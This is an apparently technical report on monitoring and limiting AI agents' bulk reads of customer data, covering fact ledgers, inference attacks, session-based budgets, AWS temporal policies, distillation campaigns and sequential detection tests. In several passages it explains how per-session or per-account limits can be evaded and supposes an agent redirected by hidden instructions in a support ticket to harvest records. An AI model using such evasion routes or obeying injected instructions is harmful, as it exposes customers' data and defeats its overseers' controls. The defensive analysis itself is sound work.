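A limit of 175 rows may have been too generous. Wu also calculated what would happen with a limit of 66 rows, chosen so that the counter would stop at the same query as FactGate. In the original order, the counter and FactGate did equally well. When the queries with new facts came first, the row counter released everything before it reached its limit. A much lower limit would prevent that, but it would also refuse harmless repeats. Even at the generous setting, the row and query counters refused between 9 and 29 queries that would have given the agent nothing new, while FactGate refused none. The table was tiny,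 so the exact figures mean little, but the reason for the difference would apply to a table of any size.

FactGate took between 21.8 and 144 times as long to answer a new query as the database took when queried directly. The largest ratio comes from a small query that went from 0.9 to 130 milliseconds, a delay that would hardly affect an agent that spends seconds composing its next step. A query for 100,000 rows went from 0.17 to 3.8 seconds. Most of the extra time on large queries goes into identifying the facts. Comparing them with the ledger took a median of 163 milliseconds when the history held about a million facts.

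Rejections are a bigger practical problem. FactGate rejects any query whose facts it can't work out exactly. After settling the set of permitted SQL constructions, Wu had a language model write queries for 40 questions, and FactGate accepted 22 of them (55%). Common features such as "or" conditions and subqueries caused many of the rejections. FactGate accepted none of the 22 query templates in TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries. Wu attributes 11 of the 18 rejections in the language model's set to gaps in the engineering, so a better version could accept more.

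A rejected query doesn't have to end the task, because the agent can reword it. In all 36 runs, an off-the-shelf agent completed its legitimate objective after one refused listing. In a separate reporting task, FactGate did not permit 5 of 28 queries at all, and a budget set in advance blocked one more. The task's full set of dependency facts exceeded that budget by only 1.8%.

The frozen copy would be awkward for a support desk, where a customer may ask about a payment made a minute ago. FactGate fits scheduled reports better. A company could still borrow FactGate's main idea and keep a set of the customers and fields each task has already obtained, without calculating the dependencies of every possible query.

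### Learning a value without reading it

Wu claims only that FactGate limits how many declared facts it releases. It does not limit what an agent can infer from those facts, and any count of records has the same weakness.

One of Wu's tests shows that counts alone can reveal a hidden value. The value was the largest sale in a ten-row table, and the test program started with only the range 0 to 2,047. It could query how many sales were above a chosen figure. Each reply was a single count that contained no sale but halved the range. After 11 counts, the program had identified the value as 1,910.

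The budget for outcome facts restricts this kind of questioning because every count adds two. With a budget of 12, the program got six answers and narrowed the value to a range of 32. With a budget of 8, it got four answers and a range of 128. The budget also restricts legitimate work. In a simulation, Wu scaled the budgets to eight sizes and compared the hidden-value search with the reporting task's 23 permitted queries. The smallest budgets that allowed all 23 queries were also the smallest that let the program find the value. The simulation covered only one task and one secret, so a better compromise may exist elsewhere, though this isn't guaranteed.

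Researchers met the problem decades ago in statistical databases, which answer questions about groups but withhold individual records. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about small groups almost never protects those records. Suppose a company reveals total spending only for groups of at least 100 customers. Someone asks for the total for 1,000 customers in a city, and then for the same group without one customer. Both groups are large enough, and the difference between the totals is that customer's spending.

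A tracker is a condition that pads out a small group in this way so that the database will answer. Denning and her colleagues proved that almost all databases have a general tracker, which works for any small group, and that it is usually easy to find. A distinct-record count would stay at zero because neither total contains a record. FactGate would do somewhat better because the first total would use up dependency facts. But the spending figures behind the second total would already be in the ledger, so FactGate would not count them again, even though the second total is the one that exposes the customer.

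*Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) studies a limit on how much the groups in different questions may overlap. It shows that the number of questions needed to isolate a value grows with the minimum group size and falls as the permitted overlap increases. A strict limit on overlap therefore makes an attack longer, but honest questions overlap too. For example, a manager who asks about all customers in a city and then about those who complained is asking about many of the same people.

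Query auditing checks for inference directly. An auditor program keeps the history of questions and answers. Before it answers a new question, it works out whether that answer, combined with the earlier ones, would determine a protected value, and refuses if it would. This would catch the subtraction in the spending example, because the two totals determine one customer's figure exactly.

A refusal can itself reveal the information it is meant to protect. Suppose three employees' salaries are secret, and the auditor has revealed that the highest is 90,000. Someone then asks for the higher of the first two. If that is also 90,000, the auditor can answer safely, since the third salary could be anything up to that amount. If it is lower, the answer would prove that the third employee earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. But anyone who knows the auditor's rule can draw the same conclusion from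 the refusal.

In *Simulatable Auditing*, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005) proposed an auditor that decides whether to answer a question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers, without looking at the true answer. The person asking could have predicted any refusal, so it reveals nothing. In the salary example, this auditor has to refuse the second question in both cases, which makes it safer but less useful. FactGate instead calculates the true result before deciding, so each refusal gives the agent a little information. Wu relies on the budget for attempts to limit how much the agent can collect.

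### Budgets for inference

The other classical approach is to add small random errors to the answers. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) worked out how large the errors must be for a database that holds one secret yes-or-no value for each of n people and answers questions about how many people in a chosen group have a "yes". If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, an efficient program that asks enough questions can reconstruct almost the whole database. For the company's 200,000 customers, the square root is about 450. An error of 5 or 10 on each count looks like sensible protection for one question, but it would not protect the customers against a very long series of questions.

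Differential privacy measures what a session has taken against a budget. It limits the factor by which the presence of one person's record can change the chance of any particular answer. In the simplest version, that factor is at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, and a standard method achieves this for a single count by adding random error with an average size of about 10. The losses add up, so ten such answers have a total ε of at most 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7. When the total reaches the budget, the system stops answering.

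Unlike a count of records, this budget guarantees a limit on what anyone can infer about a person from the answers, regardless of what they ask or what else they know. For example, the tracker fails because the random errors in the two totals hide one customer's contribution.

Zhang and He (2023) built a system of this kind called *DProvDB*. It keeps a persistent privacy budget for each analyst and records which noisy summaries the earlier answers came from, so that it can deduct less for a question that overlaps with them. When Wu reproduced its experiments, DProvDB answered up to 571 counting queries, while a basic method that treated every query as new answered 35 with the same overall budget. DProvDB's ledger saves budget much as FactGate's does, by accounting for what an analyst has already learned.

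DProvDB's answers become less accurate as its privacy budget runs down, while FactGate's stay exact until it refuses. In a sequence of 60 queries, half of them exact repeats, FactGate answered 37 and refused 23 once the budget for result facts had run out. Repeats used none of the budget. Under differential privacy, how much budget a repeat uses depends on the method, and some systems can return a stored answer without further privacy loss.

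Differential privacy can't replace a record count on the support desk, because a customer who reports three charges needs the agent to see exactly three charges, and adding random errors to a phone number makes it useless. It suits questions about groups, such as how many customers a billing fault affected, when an approximate answer is enough. The company could send those questions through a differentially private system and keep a distinct-record count for individual lookups. The agent would then have two budgets, which the company would have to consider together, because someone who has already seen a few exact records can learn more from a noisy total.

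## Where a session begins and ends

A budget limits a total only within some unit, such as one conversation or one day, and the count resets when the next unit begins. Suppose the company stops each of its support agent's sessions at 500 records, which is 0.25% of the customer table. If the desk runs 40 sessions a day, the agent can still obtain 500 × 40 = 20,000 records a day, and the whole table in ten days, without any session exceeding its limit.

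Copying the whole table in ten days requires that no two sessions fetch the same record, which would take some planning. If each session instead took 500 records at random, some would overlap, but after ten days the agent would still have about 63% of the table, or some 126,000 customers.

A limit that resets therefore only slows extraction. Cutting it to 100 records a session would stretch the sweep to 50 days, but it would also stop the agent from fetching the 130 log entries in the billing example. The company would do better to keep the session limit and add a daily limit for the whole desk. Forty ordinary sessions retrieve about 800 records a day, so a daily limit of 2,000 leaves room for a busy day. The sweep would then take at least 100 days, and a monthly limit could slow it further.

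### Five units

| Unit | What its total can reveal | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | A fast sweep over one network link | Collection over several links | Users whose requests share a link |
| Conversation | An agent that reads far too much for one exchange | Small amounts from many conversations | Unrelated questions from one person |
| Root task | A sweep that an agent divides among helpers | A series of separately approved tasks | Careful helpers and a careless one |
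| Account | Slow collection by one user over days | One person or organisation with many accounts | Colleagues who share a login |
| Linked accounts | Coordinated collection | Accounts whose connection nobody has found | Strangers who share a network or a reseller |

A connection is the easiest unit to count because the server can recognise it without help from the application. But a connection ends whenever the network fails, and a program may send several people's requests over the same one. Connections also reveal less about what an agent is doing since the July release of the Model Context Protocol, which lets any server in a pool answer any request.

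A conversation is closer to what most people mean by a session, although one person may keep a conversation open for days and another may start ten in an hour. A monitor may also check only part of a conversation. In the design by Narayan and colleagues, detection rules examine the latest ten calls, because the documented attacks they target took four to seven. Ten calls by the support agent return at most 500 records. During a full sweep of 4,000 calls, each group of ten would look much like the last, and the rules would never measure the total.

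The root task, meaning the task a person approved plus all its subtasks and helpers, is a better unit for judging whether the agent needed the data it read. The person approved the task for some purpose, and the total can be compared with that purpose. But many applications have no approval step. On the support desk, a customer's message starts the work, and the company would have to decide whether a second message about the same bill continues the first task or begins another.

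An account total can expose the ten-day sweep if the account belongs to one person. If the support agent uses a single service account for the whole desk, the total combines every employee's work, and one employee's sweep could use up the daily allowance they all share.

Wider units also hide small thefts. A session that takes 500 records instead of the usual 20 is 25 times the normal size, but it raises the desk's daily total only from 800 to 1,280, which could be a busy day. So a wide limit has to be used alongside the narrow one.

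### Helper agents and the shared ledger

An agent may divide a long task among helper agents. If every helper gets its own session, each also gets its own record limit. With a limit of 500 records per session, a support agent and its 20 helpers could obtain 21 × 500 = 10,500 records for one task.

The company could divide the original 500 among the helpers instead, giving each of them 25. But a helper that needed 130 log entries would fail while the others left most of their shares unused, and if two helpers read the same customer's record, it would count against both shares. A single ledger for the whole task avoids both problems, because every helper draws on the same total and each record counts once, no matter which helper fetched it.

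FactGate, the gateway whose ledger counts each fact once, works this way. Wu describes signed delegation in which a helper can have the same rights as its parent or narrower ones, but never wider:

1. A person approves the root task, and the system signs a grant that lists the data, fields and limits.
2. When the agent wants to delegate, a person approves a grant for the helper within the limits of the parent's grant.
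3. The helper presents its grant with its queries. If anyone has altered the grant, the signature no longer matches.
4. The gateway counts the query against the root task's budget.

The signature matters because a helper's description of itself isn't reliable. Faulty software or instructions hidden in a support ticket could lead a helper to present its work as a new task with an empty ledger. Signed delegation prevents it from doing this without another approval.

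FactGate gives each task its own budget for attempts, so the total number of attempts allowed still grows with the number of helpers. Under the default settings, ten related tasks share a limit of 128 outcome facts but can receive up to 1,280 refusals, each of which reveals a little about the data.

The shared ledger also covers only one root task. Every newly approved task starts with a full budget, and Wu leaves the total across days to the people who approve the tasks. If a manager approves a similar task every morning, the company again has a limit that resets. The manager would need to know what the earlier tasks obtained, but probably wouldn't unless the approval screen showed it.

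### Temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells session rules as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. An agent's tool calls pass through the AgentCore Gateway, which applies the customer's policies. When the policy feature became generally available in March 2026, the Gateway evaluated each request against those policies, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). By early August, AWS had added rules that take history into account, which it announced with other features in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026).

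AWS's *Temporal policies* explains how these rules, called temporal policies, use past events in a decision. The policy engine records every action in a session, including whether it succeeded or a policy denied it. Before the engine allows or denies a new request, a rule can search for earlier events by action, user or field value. It can require that a certain event has happened, count the matching events, or add up an amount from them.

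AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a private-banking agent whose trades may not total more than $60,000 in a session. Trades of $15,000 and $22,000 go through, but a third trade, of $30,000, would bring the total to $67,000, so the engine denies it. A rule can also make sending depend on what the agent has read. In a healthcare example from AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, an agent that has opened a patient's chart may not contact any outside system for the rest of the session.

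The company could use the same method for its customer records if the lookup tool reported how many records each reply contained. A rule could add up those numbers and deny further lookups once the total reached 500. The total would count rows rather than distinct records, because AWS describes counts and sums of events, not of distinct values. Unlike FactGate's ledger, it could also lag slightly behind the agent's requests, since the engine records a reply only after the action has finished.

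The customer decides what counts as a session. Its application generates an identifier and sends it in a header with every request, and the Gateway groups requests that have the same identifier. The Gateway also ties the session to the caller's verified identity, so two people who send the same identifier have separate histories.

AWS states that the Gateway does not establish a session for a request with a missing or empty identifier, and that the request fails with a validation error if the customer has a temporal policy in place. This is the safe choice because an application could otherwise escape the count by leaving out the header. According to AWS's post on the banking agent, the service instead generates the missing identifier, but the documentation explicitly rules this out. If the service did generate one, each such request would have an empty history, and an application that never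 sent an identifier would never build up a total.

AWS recommends starting with a new identifier for each conversation. It also describes using one per task for work with several steps, and a stable one per user for daily limits. It warns against creating a new identifier for every request, which leaves no history to evaluate, and against using one identifier for all users, which merges their actions. An identifier for each conversation would still leave the support desk exposed to the ten-day sweep because, according to the documentation, "Starting a new session begins a new count."

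A stable identifier for each user would help, but only within a day, because a rule can look back at most 24 hours. A ten-day total needs another system. Several agents working for one user could also delay each other if they share a session, because the engine handles only one authorisation request at a time in each session. AWS advises keeping sessions as narrow as possible. When a customer adds or edits a temporal policy, AWS ends the active sessions, and the next ones start with no history. This avoids judging old events by new rules, but a company that tightened its limit at noon would also lose the morning's totals.

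For delegated work, the Gateway issues a signed token that contains the session identifier and the original caller's identity. As a request passes to an agent and back through the Gateway to a tool, the platform exchanges the token for a new one with the same two details. A downstream agent therefore continues the existing history and can't alter the token to start another. This works only within a single AWS account and region. A customer that routes requests through its own equipment has to forward the token itself.

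All of this relies on knowing who the caller is. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who sends the same session identifier shares one history, so one caller's lookups count against another's limit, and AWS calls temporal policies there "advisory only". Elsewhere in the service, a calling program can pass on a user's name in a header that nobody verifies, which makes totals for each user unreliable because the program can supply any name. AWS recommends a signed identity token for production systems because the service can check who issued it and whether it has expired.

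### The distillation campaigns

Even reliable account totals fail to reveal extraction when an organisation has enough accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a large case in which the material extracted was a model's abilities rather than customer records. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had done it with Anthropic's Claude models, in breach of the company's terms.

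Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, for a total of over 16 million through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which someone who programs with Claude every day could easily exceed. Some accounts must have been much busier than others, but the average shows why a limit on each account would have worked poorly.

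The content of a single request was no more revealing. Anthropic gives a sample prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as many honest customers might. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, Anthropic also found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic identified the companies by comparing network addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other firms had observed the same actors on their own platforms.

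Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Thousands of accounts switching together suggest a common operator, although it would be unremarkable for one customer to switch to a new model on its first day.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported a second set of cases, in which the number of exchanges per account varied enormously. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, made through just over 3,500 accounts, to operators linked to Alibaba. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, so account totals alone might have drawn attention. All the accounts used the same fixed prompt,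 which linked them to one another.

Moonshot's traffic was spread much more thinly. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that the company forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account sent about 56 requests on average, or fewer than six a day. Any per-account limit low enough to stop this would also stop ordinary customers.

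Anthropic is an interested party. It competes with the companies it accuses and has consistently favoured restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out. In its February post, Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for limiting chip exports. The post gives totals and describes the signals but doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't check how many accounts Anthropic may have linked by mistake. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment after the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

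Kanchwala (2026), in *You've Stolen Data Too*, reports that Elon Musk and others called Anthropic hypocritical because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its own training data. This may weaken Anthropic's moral case, but it has no bearing on whether the accounts were coordinated. Anthropic's claim of coordination has some outside support. OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of distillation, and two days before the September report, American agencies including the FBI named six Chinese companies, among them all three from February. Neither accusation confirms Anthropic's counts, and OpenAI and the American government have interests of their own.

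### What wider units cost

To detect a ten-day sweep, a company has to keep at least ten days of history showing which records each account obtained. At one bit per customer per day, 30 days of history take only 750 kilobytes per account. A program can combine the daily lists to count the distinct records. It can then delete the oldest list each night.

But those lists also show which customers each employee looked up over the past month, so the lists themselves are sensitive. An employee's lookups might include a neighbour or a former partner, for good reasons or bad ones. The company can reduce the risk by leaving out the text of questions and restricting who may open the lists. AWS's 24-hour limit leaves much less history that could leak, but it misses extraction that takes longer than a day.

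Linking accounts is more intrusive because it requires payment details, network addresses, timing and often the prompts. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. This made the attribution more convincing, but the same technique could identify an innocent customer who wanted to stay anonymous.

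The September cases involved people who may never have chosen to deal with Anthropic. According to Infobae, the requests Moonshot forwarded came from its own customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model. Exame reports that some exchanges in the campaigns contained sensitive information about individual users and large companies. An investigator who reads such exchanges to prove that the accounts are linked also reads private information about people who had no part in the scheme.

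A wide group can also get the wrong people blamed. In one case Anthropic described in February, a reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Blocking the whole network would stop the campaign but also cut off those customers, some of whom may not have known how their reseller obtained access.

The same can happen with no attacker involved. If 300 people in one office share a network address and each obtains 20 records, the address's total can reach 6,000, twelve times the limit for one session. A group limit has to allow for the group's size, which the defender may not know. It is safer to require several independent signs before linking accounts, and to treat a group's total as a reason to investigate rather than as grounds for blocking every member. The support desk can avoid most of this difficulty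 by giving each employee a separate account, because it then knows who holds each one without inferring it from shared addresses.

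## Statistical tests for a pattern of extraction

If an alarm goes off only when a session's running total reaches 500 records, an agent can take 499 customers' details without triggering it. Statistical tests measure how a session collects its records, a pattern that can differ from ordinary work well before the total is large.

### Five signs of a sweep

Copying a whole table efficiently leaves a recognisable pattern in the log, but every part of that pattern also occurs in legitimate work.

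| Sign | Why extraction produces it | Legitimate task that also shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading identifiers in order | It covers every record once, and the program only has to remember where it stopped | Moving the records to a new system |
| Steady growth in coverage | Almost every reply contains new records, and no answer brings the work to an end | Building a search index |
| Few returns to the same record | One reading is enough to copy a record | Sending every customer a notice of new prices |
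| Even timing | A loop issues the next request as soon as the last reply arrives | A nightly data transfer |
| No later use of the records | The aim is to have the records, not to answer a question with them | Looking for duplicate accounts, where most comparisons find nothing |

In an ordinary support session, coverage levels off once the agent has found what it needs, and the agent often reopens a record to check a detail. In the earlier table of invented sessions, repeats made up a third of the rows in the support session and none in the full sweep. But they made up almost half the rows in the session with half-overlapping pages, so by repeats alone, that session looks more ordinary than the support session.

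Evenly spaced requests are weaker evidence of extraction when they come from an agent than when they come from a person. A clerk who opened a new record every second for an hour would be unusual, but any agent works at machine speed, and one fetching the pages of a long result will do so at fairly regular intervals.

Whether the agent later uses the records it reads probably separates theft from honest work better than the other signs, but it is the hardest to observe. A database log contains only the reads, so the company has to compare them with the agent's replies, ticket updates and calculations. Even then, an agent can use a record that never appears in its output. For example, an agent that reads 130 log entries and reports that 130 payments failed has used every entry without naming any customer.

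The signs also tend to appear together for innocent reasons. A data migration reads identifiers in order, covers the table steadily, visits each record once and keeps an even pace. A monitor that treated these as four independent pieces of evidence would greatly overestimate the probability of theft.

A busy system handles too many queries for anyone to look for these signs by eye. Kul, Luong and colleagues (2016), in *Summarizing Large Query Logs in Ettu*, describe a log from a major US bank that held nearly 17 million queries from 19 hours, or about 250 a second. Their software groups queries with a similar structure and can replace constants, such as a customer number, with a placeholder. A summary with placeholders would show a sweep as one query repeated thousands of times, but it would omit the customer numbers needed to tell whether the agent went through the customers in order.

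### Baselines for users, roles and peers

The company needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour, to judge whether a session is unusual. Security vendors sell this kind of comparison as user and entity behaviour analytics. An entity can be a device, a server or an application, so the term can also cover an agent.

The choice of baseline affects who gets flagged. Suppose one employee uses the support agent to handle refunds, and her sessions average 60 records instead of the usual 20. She looks suspicious every day when compared with everyone else on the desk, even though this is normal for her. An employee who has looked up far too many customers since the day he started also looks normal against his own history, so only a comparison with colleagues can expose him.

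A baseline for a role, such as "support staff", pools the activity of everyone in that role, so the company maintains fewer profiles and has more data for each. The survey *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan, 2020) describes a detector that learns to predict a sender's role from a query and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the sender's real role. This detector can't handle people with several roles, and it would miss a support agent that makes thousands of typical support queries.

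Peer groups can be narrower than roles. In *elicit*, Maloof and Stephens (2007) compared each office worker's activity with their past activity, with that of colleagues in the same job or department, and with that of a social network that the software inferred from emails, departments and shared projects. One detector flagged anyone who took an excessive number of documents from the folders of people outside that network.

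None of these comparisons can show why someone behaved unusually. Kul and colleagues give the example of a bank teller in Buffalo who withdraws a large sum for a client from California. The client may have just moved and be buying a house, or the teller may be committing fraud. To decide between these explanations, an analyst needs to know what triggered the alarm, which is why Khan and colleagues favour profiles that a person can read.

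A new agent has no past sessions to compare with. *DBSAFE* (Sallam, Bertino and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical system, which builds profiles of normal users and applications during a training phase and then looks for deviations from them. The training phase has to be long to capture rare behaviour. If the company wants to know how many records the busiest 0.1% of sessions retrieve, and wants to see ten such sessions before it trusts the figure, it needs 10,000 sessions. At 40 sessions a day, that takes 250 days.

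The agent may well change before then. Its supplier can replace the underlying model, and the company can edit its instructions or give it another tool. Raising the page size from 50 to 100 would immediately cut the number of calls in a long search by about half. Khan and colleagues criticise the approaches they reviewed for not allowing regular updates to their profiles. This limitation is an inconvenience when monitoring employees but a much bigger problem with agents. But if the company updates the baseline too readily, a slow extraction can become part of what the monitor treats as normal.

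Peer comparison is less useful for agents than for people. The company's other support agents probably run the same model, so if an upgrade makes one of them read too many records, the others will start doing so on the same day. Other kinds of agents are poor comparisons because their tasks differ. Before the new version goes live, the company could instead run it on a few thousand past tickets, using a test copy of the table. This would provide a rough baseline on the first day, but only for the kinds of questions customers have asked before.

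### The cumulative sum test

Suppose the company knows from a good baseline that ordinary sessions obtain an average of 2 new records a minute. An extraction at 3,000 a minute would be obvious immediately, but one at 5 a minute would not, because about 5% of minutes in ordinary sessions contain 5 or more new records by chance, and about 12% of the slower extraction's minutes contain 2 or fewer.

The cumulative sum test adds up weak evidence of this kind. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, for inspecting the output of a production process. The monitor keeps a score S, which starts at zero, and updates it every minute:

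S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the number of new records in the latest minute, and k is an allowance between the normal rate and the rate the company wants to detect. The score S rises after a minute with more than k new records and falls after a minute with fewer. It can't go below zero, so a quiet hour doesn't hide a later rise. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

The two rates determine the best value of k if the counts have a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. The probability of x records in a minute is e^(−5) × 5^x ÷ x! under extraction and e^(−2) × 2^x ÷ x! in ordinary work. Dividing the first by the second gives e^(−3) × 2.5^x, which exceeds 1 when x is greater than 3 ÷ ln 2.5. So k should be set to this threshold, about 3.27. A minute with 4 new records is evidence for extraction, and a minute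 with 3 is slight evidence against it.

With h = 11, a session might go like this (the counts are invented, and extraction starts in minute 4):

| Minute | New records | S after the minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.46 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.19 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.92 |
| 8 | 7 | 8.65 |
| 9 | 5 | 10.38 |
| 10 | 6 | 13.11 (alarm) |

The natural alternative is an alarm that goes off at 10 or more new records in one minute. It would not go off in this session, where no minute has more than 7. An ordinary minute has about a 1 in 21,500 chance of reaching 10. A minute of extraction has about a 3.2% chance, so the average wait for an alarm during extraction is 31 minutes.

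| Alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay at 5 records a minute | Records taken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more records in one minute | 21,500 minutes | 31 minutes | 157 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 11 | About 130,000 minutes | 7 minutes | 36 |
| Cumulative sum, h = 9 | About 21,500 minutes | 6 minutes | 30 |

The figures for the cumulative sum come from a standard approximation, but the average time between false alarms also has a guaranteed minimum. At S = 11, the recent minutes are 2.5^11, or about 24,000, times as probable under extraction as in ordinary work, and the minimum is that same number of minutes. So the test with h = 11 is better than the fixed alarm in both respects. With h = 9, the two would be about equally prone to false alarms.

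The desk's 40 daily sessions add up to 400 minutes, so the fixed alarm would sound by mistake about once every 54 days. It would also miss about 72% of ten-minute sessions that ran at 5 records a minute, because no single minute in them would reach 10. The cumulative sum would usually catch them.

The faster alarm spares only about 120 customers, and a company might reasonably decide that this isn't worth another piece of software. A faster alarm would matter more if each record were a medical file, or if the company wanted to detect a smaller increase. At 3 records a minute, the fixed alarm takes about 900 minutes on average, and the agent obtains some 2,700 records in that time. The cumulative sum would need a lower k to detect this extraction, because with k at 3.27 an average minute of it would lower the score. The company should therefore set k for the smallest increase it cares about,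 or run two tests with different settings.

All these figures assume that the count in one minute is independent of the counts before it. Real sessions break this assumption. For example, a billing fault brings many similar complaints on the same morning, and each one requires more lookups than usual. If busy minutes come in clusters, false alarms will be more frequent than the table shows, possibly much more.

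Pagination is a worse problem. The agent in the billing example fetched 130 log entries in three calls. If those entries concern 130 different customers and the monitor counts each as a new record, S jumps to about 127 within a minute. Under the Poisson model, such a jump is practically impossible, although the agent is doing ordinary work. The company could limit how much any one minute adds to S. The test would then react more slowly to a fast sweep, but a simple limit on the total would catch that anyway.

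Maloof and Stephens had a similar problem with office software, since one search of a large shared drive could generate a huge number of events. They treated each automatic burst, meaning more than 20 events at over two a second, as a single larger event, which kept one command from dominating the statistics. It would make sense to group an agent's pages in the same way when counting its searches, but the company would still have to count the records inside each group.

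### A precedent from port scanning

Network defenders have faced a similar problem in detecting port scans, and have used sequential tests, in which the result is updated after every observation. In a port scan, an attacker tries to connect to many machines to find out which ones offer a service. Every attempt is a normal network request, and a legitimate program may well contact a machine that doesn't answer.

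*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jaeyeon Jung, Vern Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to detect scanners by their failed connection attempts. Scanners fail much more often than ordinary visitors because they don't know which machines exist. Suppose 80% of an ordinary visitor's attempts succeed and only 20% of a scanner's do. The method tracks how likely the observed results are for a scanner relative to an ordinary visitor. Each failure multiplies this ratio by four, and each success divides it by four. If the alarm goes off at a ratio of 99, it takes four failures in a row to trigger it (4⁴ = 256), since three only reach 64. The paper reports that the method needed only four or five attempts in practice.

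A sweep of the customer table produces few failures, because the records exist and the agent is allowed to read them. The company would need some other yes-or-no fact that differs between honest work and extraction, such as whether the record belongs to a customer with an open ticket. If this were true of 80% of records in ordinary sessions and 20% in sweeps, the same arithmetic would apply. The test would also flag the honest billing investigation by about the fourth log entry from a customer who hadn't complained.

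The port-scan method assumes that a visitor either is or isn't a scanner from the first attempt, whereas the cumulative sum is designed to detect a change partway through. For example, an agent might work normally for an hour, then read a support ticket containing hidden instructions and start to collect records.

### Decoy records

The company can also add records of fictitious customers to the table and raise an alarm when anyone reads one. These decoys never write to the support desk, so an agent that looks up only customers who do will never need their records.

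If 200 of 200,000 records are decoys, an agent that reads 3,000 records at random has a (1 − 0.015)^200, or about 5%, chance of missing every decoy, and so about a 95% chance of reading at least one. The same odds apply to an agent that reads records in order, if the company has placed the decoys at random.

On average, a sweep reaches its first decoy after about 1,000 records, which takes 20 seconds at full speed and more than three hours at 5 records a minute. Decoys therefore detect a small increase far more slowly than the cumulative sum does. But they need no baseline, so they are useful for a new agent, and they don't depend on where a session begins or ends. In the ten-day sweep described earlier, each 500-record session would have about a 39% chance of reaching a decoy. With 40 such sessions a day, the first alarm would almost certainly come on the first day.

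False alarms come from legitimate work that isn't about a particular customer. A full export, backup or migration touches all 200 decoys. Broad searches can also return them. If decoys matched a search as often as real customers do, a search that returned 130 different customers would include at least one decoy about 12% of the time. The company could avoid this by giving decoys no payment history, but that would make them easier to recognise as fakes.

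The company also has to keep decoys out of mailings, invoices and sales figures. The program that removes them needs a list of decoys, which the company must keep away from the agent. But if a decoy has its own email address, a message to that address shows that customer data has left the company, even if every monitor missed the theft.

### What studies of insider detection found

Most evidence about these methods comes from research on insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access. Insiders are similar to an AI support agent with permission to read any record, but they work at human speed.

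Maloof and Stephens ran one of the more realistic tests. Sensors on a large company's internal network collected traffic on 284 days, and software converted it into more than 91 million events, such as opening a file, searching or printing, by over 3,900 users. Because the company knew of no theft in this data, a red team (people who play the attackers in a test) acted out scenarios based on public espionage cases while everyone else worked normally. In one scenario, a system administrator collected financial reports, and in another, a disgruntled employee gathered sensitive documents before leaving.

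The detection system, ELICIT, had 76 detectors, each for one kind of activity. One flagged an unusual number of documents opened in 15 minutes. Another flagged printing on a different floor, since employees printed about 95% of documents on their own floor. A Bayesian network, a model that combines evidence using the rules of probability, converted the alerts into a daily threat score for each user. Three experts on insider cases supplied many of the network's probabilities.

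ELICIT flagged the red team's members on 16 of the 19 days they were active, a detection rate of 84%. On an average day it scored 1,548 users and flagged 23 who were not part of the test, a false positive rate of 1.5%. Analysts could dismiss these false alarms quickly because the system displayed each user's job and past activity next to the alert.

Two of the three missed days came from one scenario, in which an insider took software from an internal server. The researchers had built detectors for documents but none for that server. The third was the first day of the financial scenario, when the insider produced only 135 events and set off two detectors. On that insider's next two active days, 20 or more detectors fired.

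Activity volume alone doesn't seem to explain the results. Among users who scored above the threshold, the correlation between the number of events and the threat score was close to zero. However, every detected scenario was in the top quarter of users for total daily activity, so the test provides little evidence about an insider who works slowly.

Administrative staff made up 10% of the users and caused 39% of the false alarms. If they were also 10% of the people active each day, about 6% of them were falsely flagged each day, compared with 1% of everyone else. Their jobs involve many documents from many departments, which is the pattern ELICIT looked for. A general-purpose agent that helps several departments would probably cause false alarms for the same reason.

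The detection rate is less certain than the false positive rate because it rests on six runs by three people. The researchers excluded two more runs because a wrong setting had sent the traffic around their sensors. They also asked the red team to keep its malicious activity separate from its normal work, which may have made the malicious activity easier to spot.

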